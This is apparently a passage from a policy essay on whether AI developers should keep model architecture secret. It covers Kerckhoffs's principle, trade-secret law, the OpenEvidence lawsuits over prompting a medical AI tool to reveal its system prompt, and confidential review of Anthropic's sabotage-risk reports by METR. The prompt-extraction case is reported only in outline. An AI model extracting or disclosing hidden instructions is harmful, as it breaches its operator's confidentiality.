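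Secrecy might help more against attempts to steal the weights. Most attacks that recover weights from a model's outputs or a chip's emissions start from a known architecture, so hiding it gives the attacker more to work out. But none of these attacks has come close to recovering all the weights of a frontier model. Xiao and colleagues also expect that knowing the architecture would help attackers copy a model or work out whose data it was trained on, though they tested only adversarial examples.

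Secrecy could matter most for vision systems in cars and cameras, because the image experiments apply to them fairly directly. But these devices are also the easiest targets for someone with an antenna or a probe.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long argued against relying on secret designs. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern version, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should be secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system".

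Users can replace a captured key in minutes, but if the system's security depends on a secret design and that design leaks, they have to replace every machine that uses it. A public design also gets more scrutiny, so friendly experts have a better chance of finding its flaws before an enemy does.

The principle applies well to a model's safeguards. A developer that relied on attackers not knowing the number of layers could not easily restore that protection after a leak, since changing the number usually means training a new model. Developers should design safeguards that work even against someone who knows the architecture. They can still keep the architecture secret for extra protection, as some governments do with their ciphers.

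The comparison with ciphers fails in two ways, though. A model's weights are the closest thing it has to a key, and a developer can't replace those in minutes either. More importantly, Kerckhoffs was writing about protecting messages, whereas a company that hides a new kind of attention from its competitors wants to protect the design itself. His principle gives the company no reason to publish that design.

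### Trade-secret law

Trade secret law gives secret architectures some protection, but not against outsiders who work them out honestly. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The Act doesn't count reverse engineering as improper. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive has similar conditions, and allows people to learn a secret by observing, studying or testing a publicly available product. According to its preamble, reverse engineering is lawful unless a contract forbids it.

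Outsiders now find it much harder to measure a model's width. In early 2024, measuring the width of OpenAI's babbage-002 cost $2, so a court might well have decided that it was "readily ascertainable". Measuring the width of a current model from single logprobs could cost $400,000 and still give the wrong answer. By restricting their APIs, developers have therefore probably strengthened their legal position as well.

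Developers can also use contracts to keep an architecture secret. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have forbidden customers to try to discover the underlying components of its models. A developer can close the account of a customer who breaks such a term, or sue for breach of contract. But the contract binds only people who agreed to it. If a researcher published a model's width, a competitor could read the paper without breaking any agreement, and a figure that everyone in the industry knows can't remain a trade secret.

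### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

The closest court cases so far concern system prompts, the hidden instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to access the tool and then prompting it to reveal its instructions. The claims included trade secret theft, breach of contract and computer fraud.

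Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing, in JD Supra's summary, that it had seen only what a public interface showed it and that sending prompts to such an interface is lawful reverse engineering. The lawyers Gershenson and Pope (2026) write in *Trade Secrets 2026* that if users can get proprietary information from a model just by asking, it isn't clear what they can't readily ascertain. Companies have answered by comparing models to ordinary software, whose source code can stay a trade secret even after the public has the finished program.

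The court never had to decide, because OpenEvidence withdrew the suit after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, but the two companies settled in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026). OpenEvidence had already settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, in 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

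Someone who estimates a model's architecture from their own paid account would probably have a better defence than Pathway. They wouldn't be using stolen credentials, and the model wouldn't output a confidential text word for word. But a developer could argue that an architecture isn't "readily ascertainable" if measuring it takes billions of requests.

The law firm Steptoe notes that patents tend to suit inventions that others can reverse engineer. But an inventor has to publish the details to get a patent, so a developer would give up secrecy in exchange for the exclusive right to use the idea.

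### The case for publishing

Published dimensions would make it easier to compare developers. If two models did equally well and one used a fifth as many active parameters, its developer would have found a better design or a better way to train it. Customers may not care, since they can already compare quality and price. Developers would need to publish both total and active parameter counts, because one without the other can mislead. Kimi K2 has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but it does about a twelfth as much arithmetic per token because it uses only 32.6 billion of them at a time.

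Another argument for disclosure is accountability. Laws in the EU and California single out models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Anyone who knew a model's active parameter count and the number of training tokens could estimate whether it exceeded those thresholds. The parameter count alone wouldn't be enough, though, and regulators can ask for the compute figure directly.

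Knowing a model's architecture would help auditors less than it first appears. A customer who knew a model's true width could in principle check whether the API was serving a model of that width, but the leading APIs mostly no longer return the data needed to do this. Auditors can also detect many changes without knowing the architecture, by comparing a model's answers over time.

Researchers would probably benefit most. An official size for GPT-5.5 would show whether Li's method works for the largest closed models. Safety researchers could also better judge whether results from small open models are likely to hold for much larger closed ones.

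The main objection to publishing architecture details is that they may help competitors as well as researchers. Some would add that faster competitors leave everyone less time to make AI safe. This is a serious argument for keeping training methods secret, but it's hard to see how a parameter count would speed up a competitor much. A developer worried even about that could publish the count after retiring the model.

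### Telling regulators and evaluators in confidence

A developer can also disclose information to people who agree not to publish it. Developers report architecture and parameter counts this way on the EU's form. Independent experts can review confidential material too. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and examined the redactions for the public version. Two months later, METR (2026) publicly said that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. An evaluator can therefore accept confidential information and still criticise the company that provided it.

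The private version of a document can contain important information that the public version omits. Brinsa reports that the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up of its research from AI at less than double, while the private version gave a central estimate just below double and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers with only the public report could not have compared that finding with Anthropic's private estimate.

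This arrangement still depends on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data and redact what METR wrote. METR had the right to say when a redaction affected its conclusions, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which other experts might have weighed differently.

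Architecture should be easier to handle in this way, because an evaluator can check a parameter count without much interpretation. The evaluator could then publish a limited statement, for example that an outside estimate was within 20% of the true size or that two products share the same design. OpenAI did something similar in 2024, when it let readers know, without revealing the figures, that Carlini and colleagues had correctly measured the widths of two gpt-3.5-turbo models.
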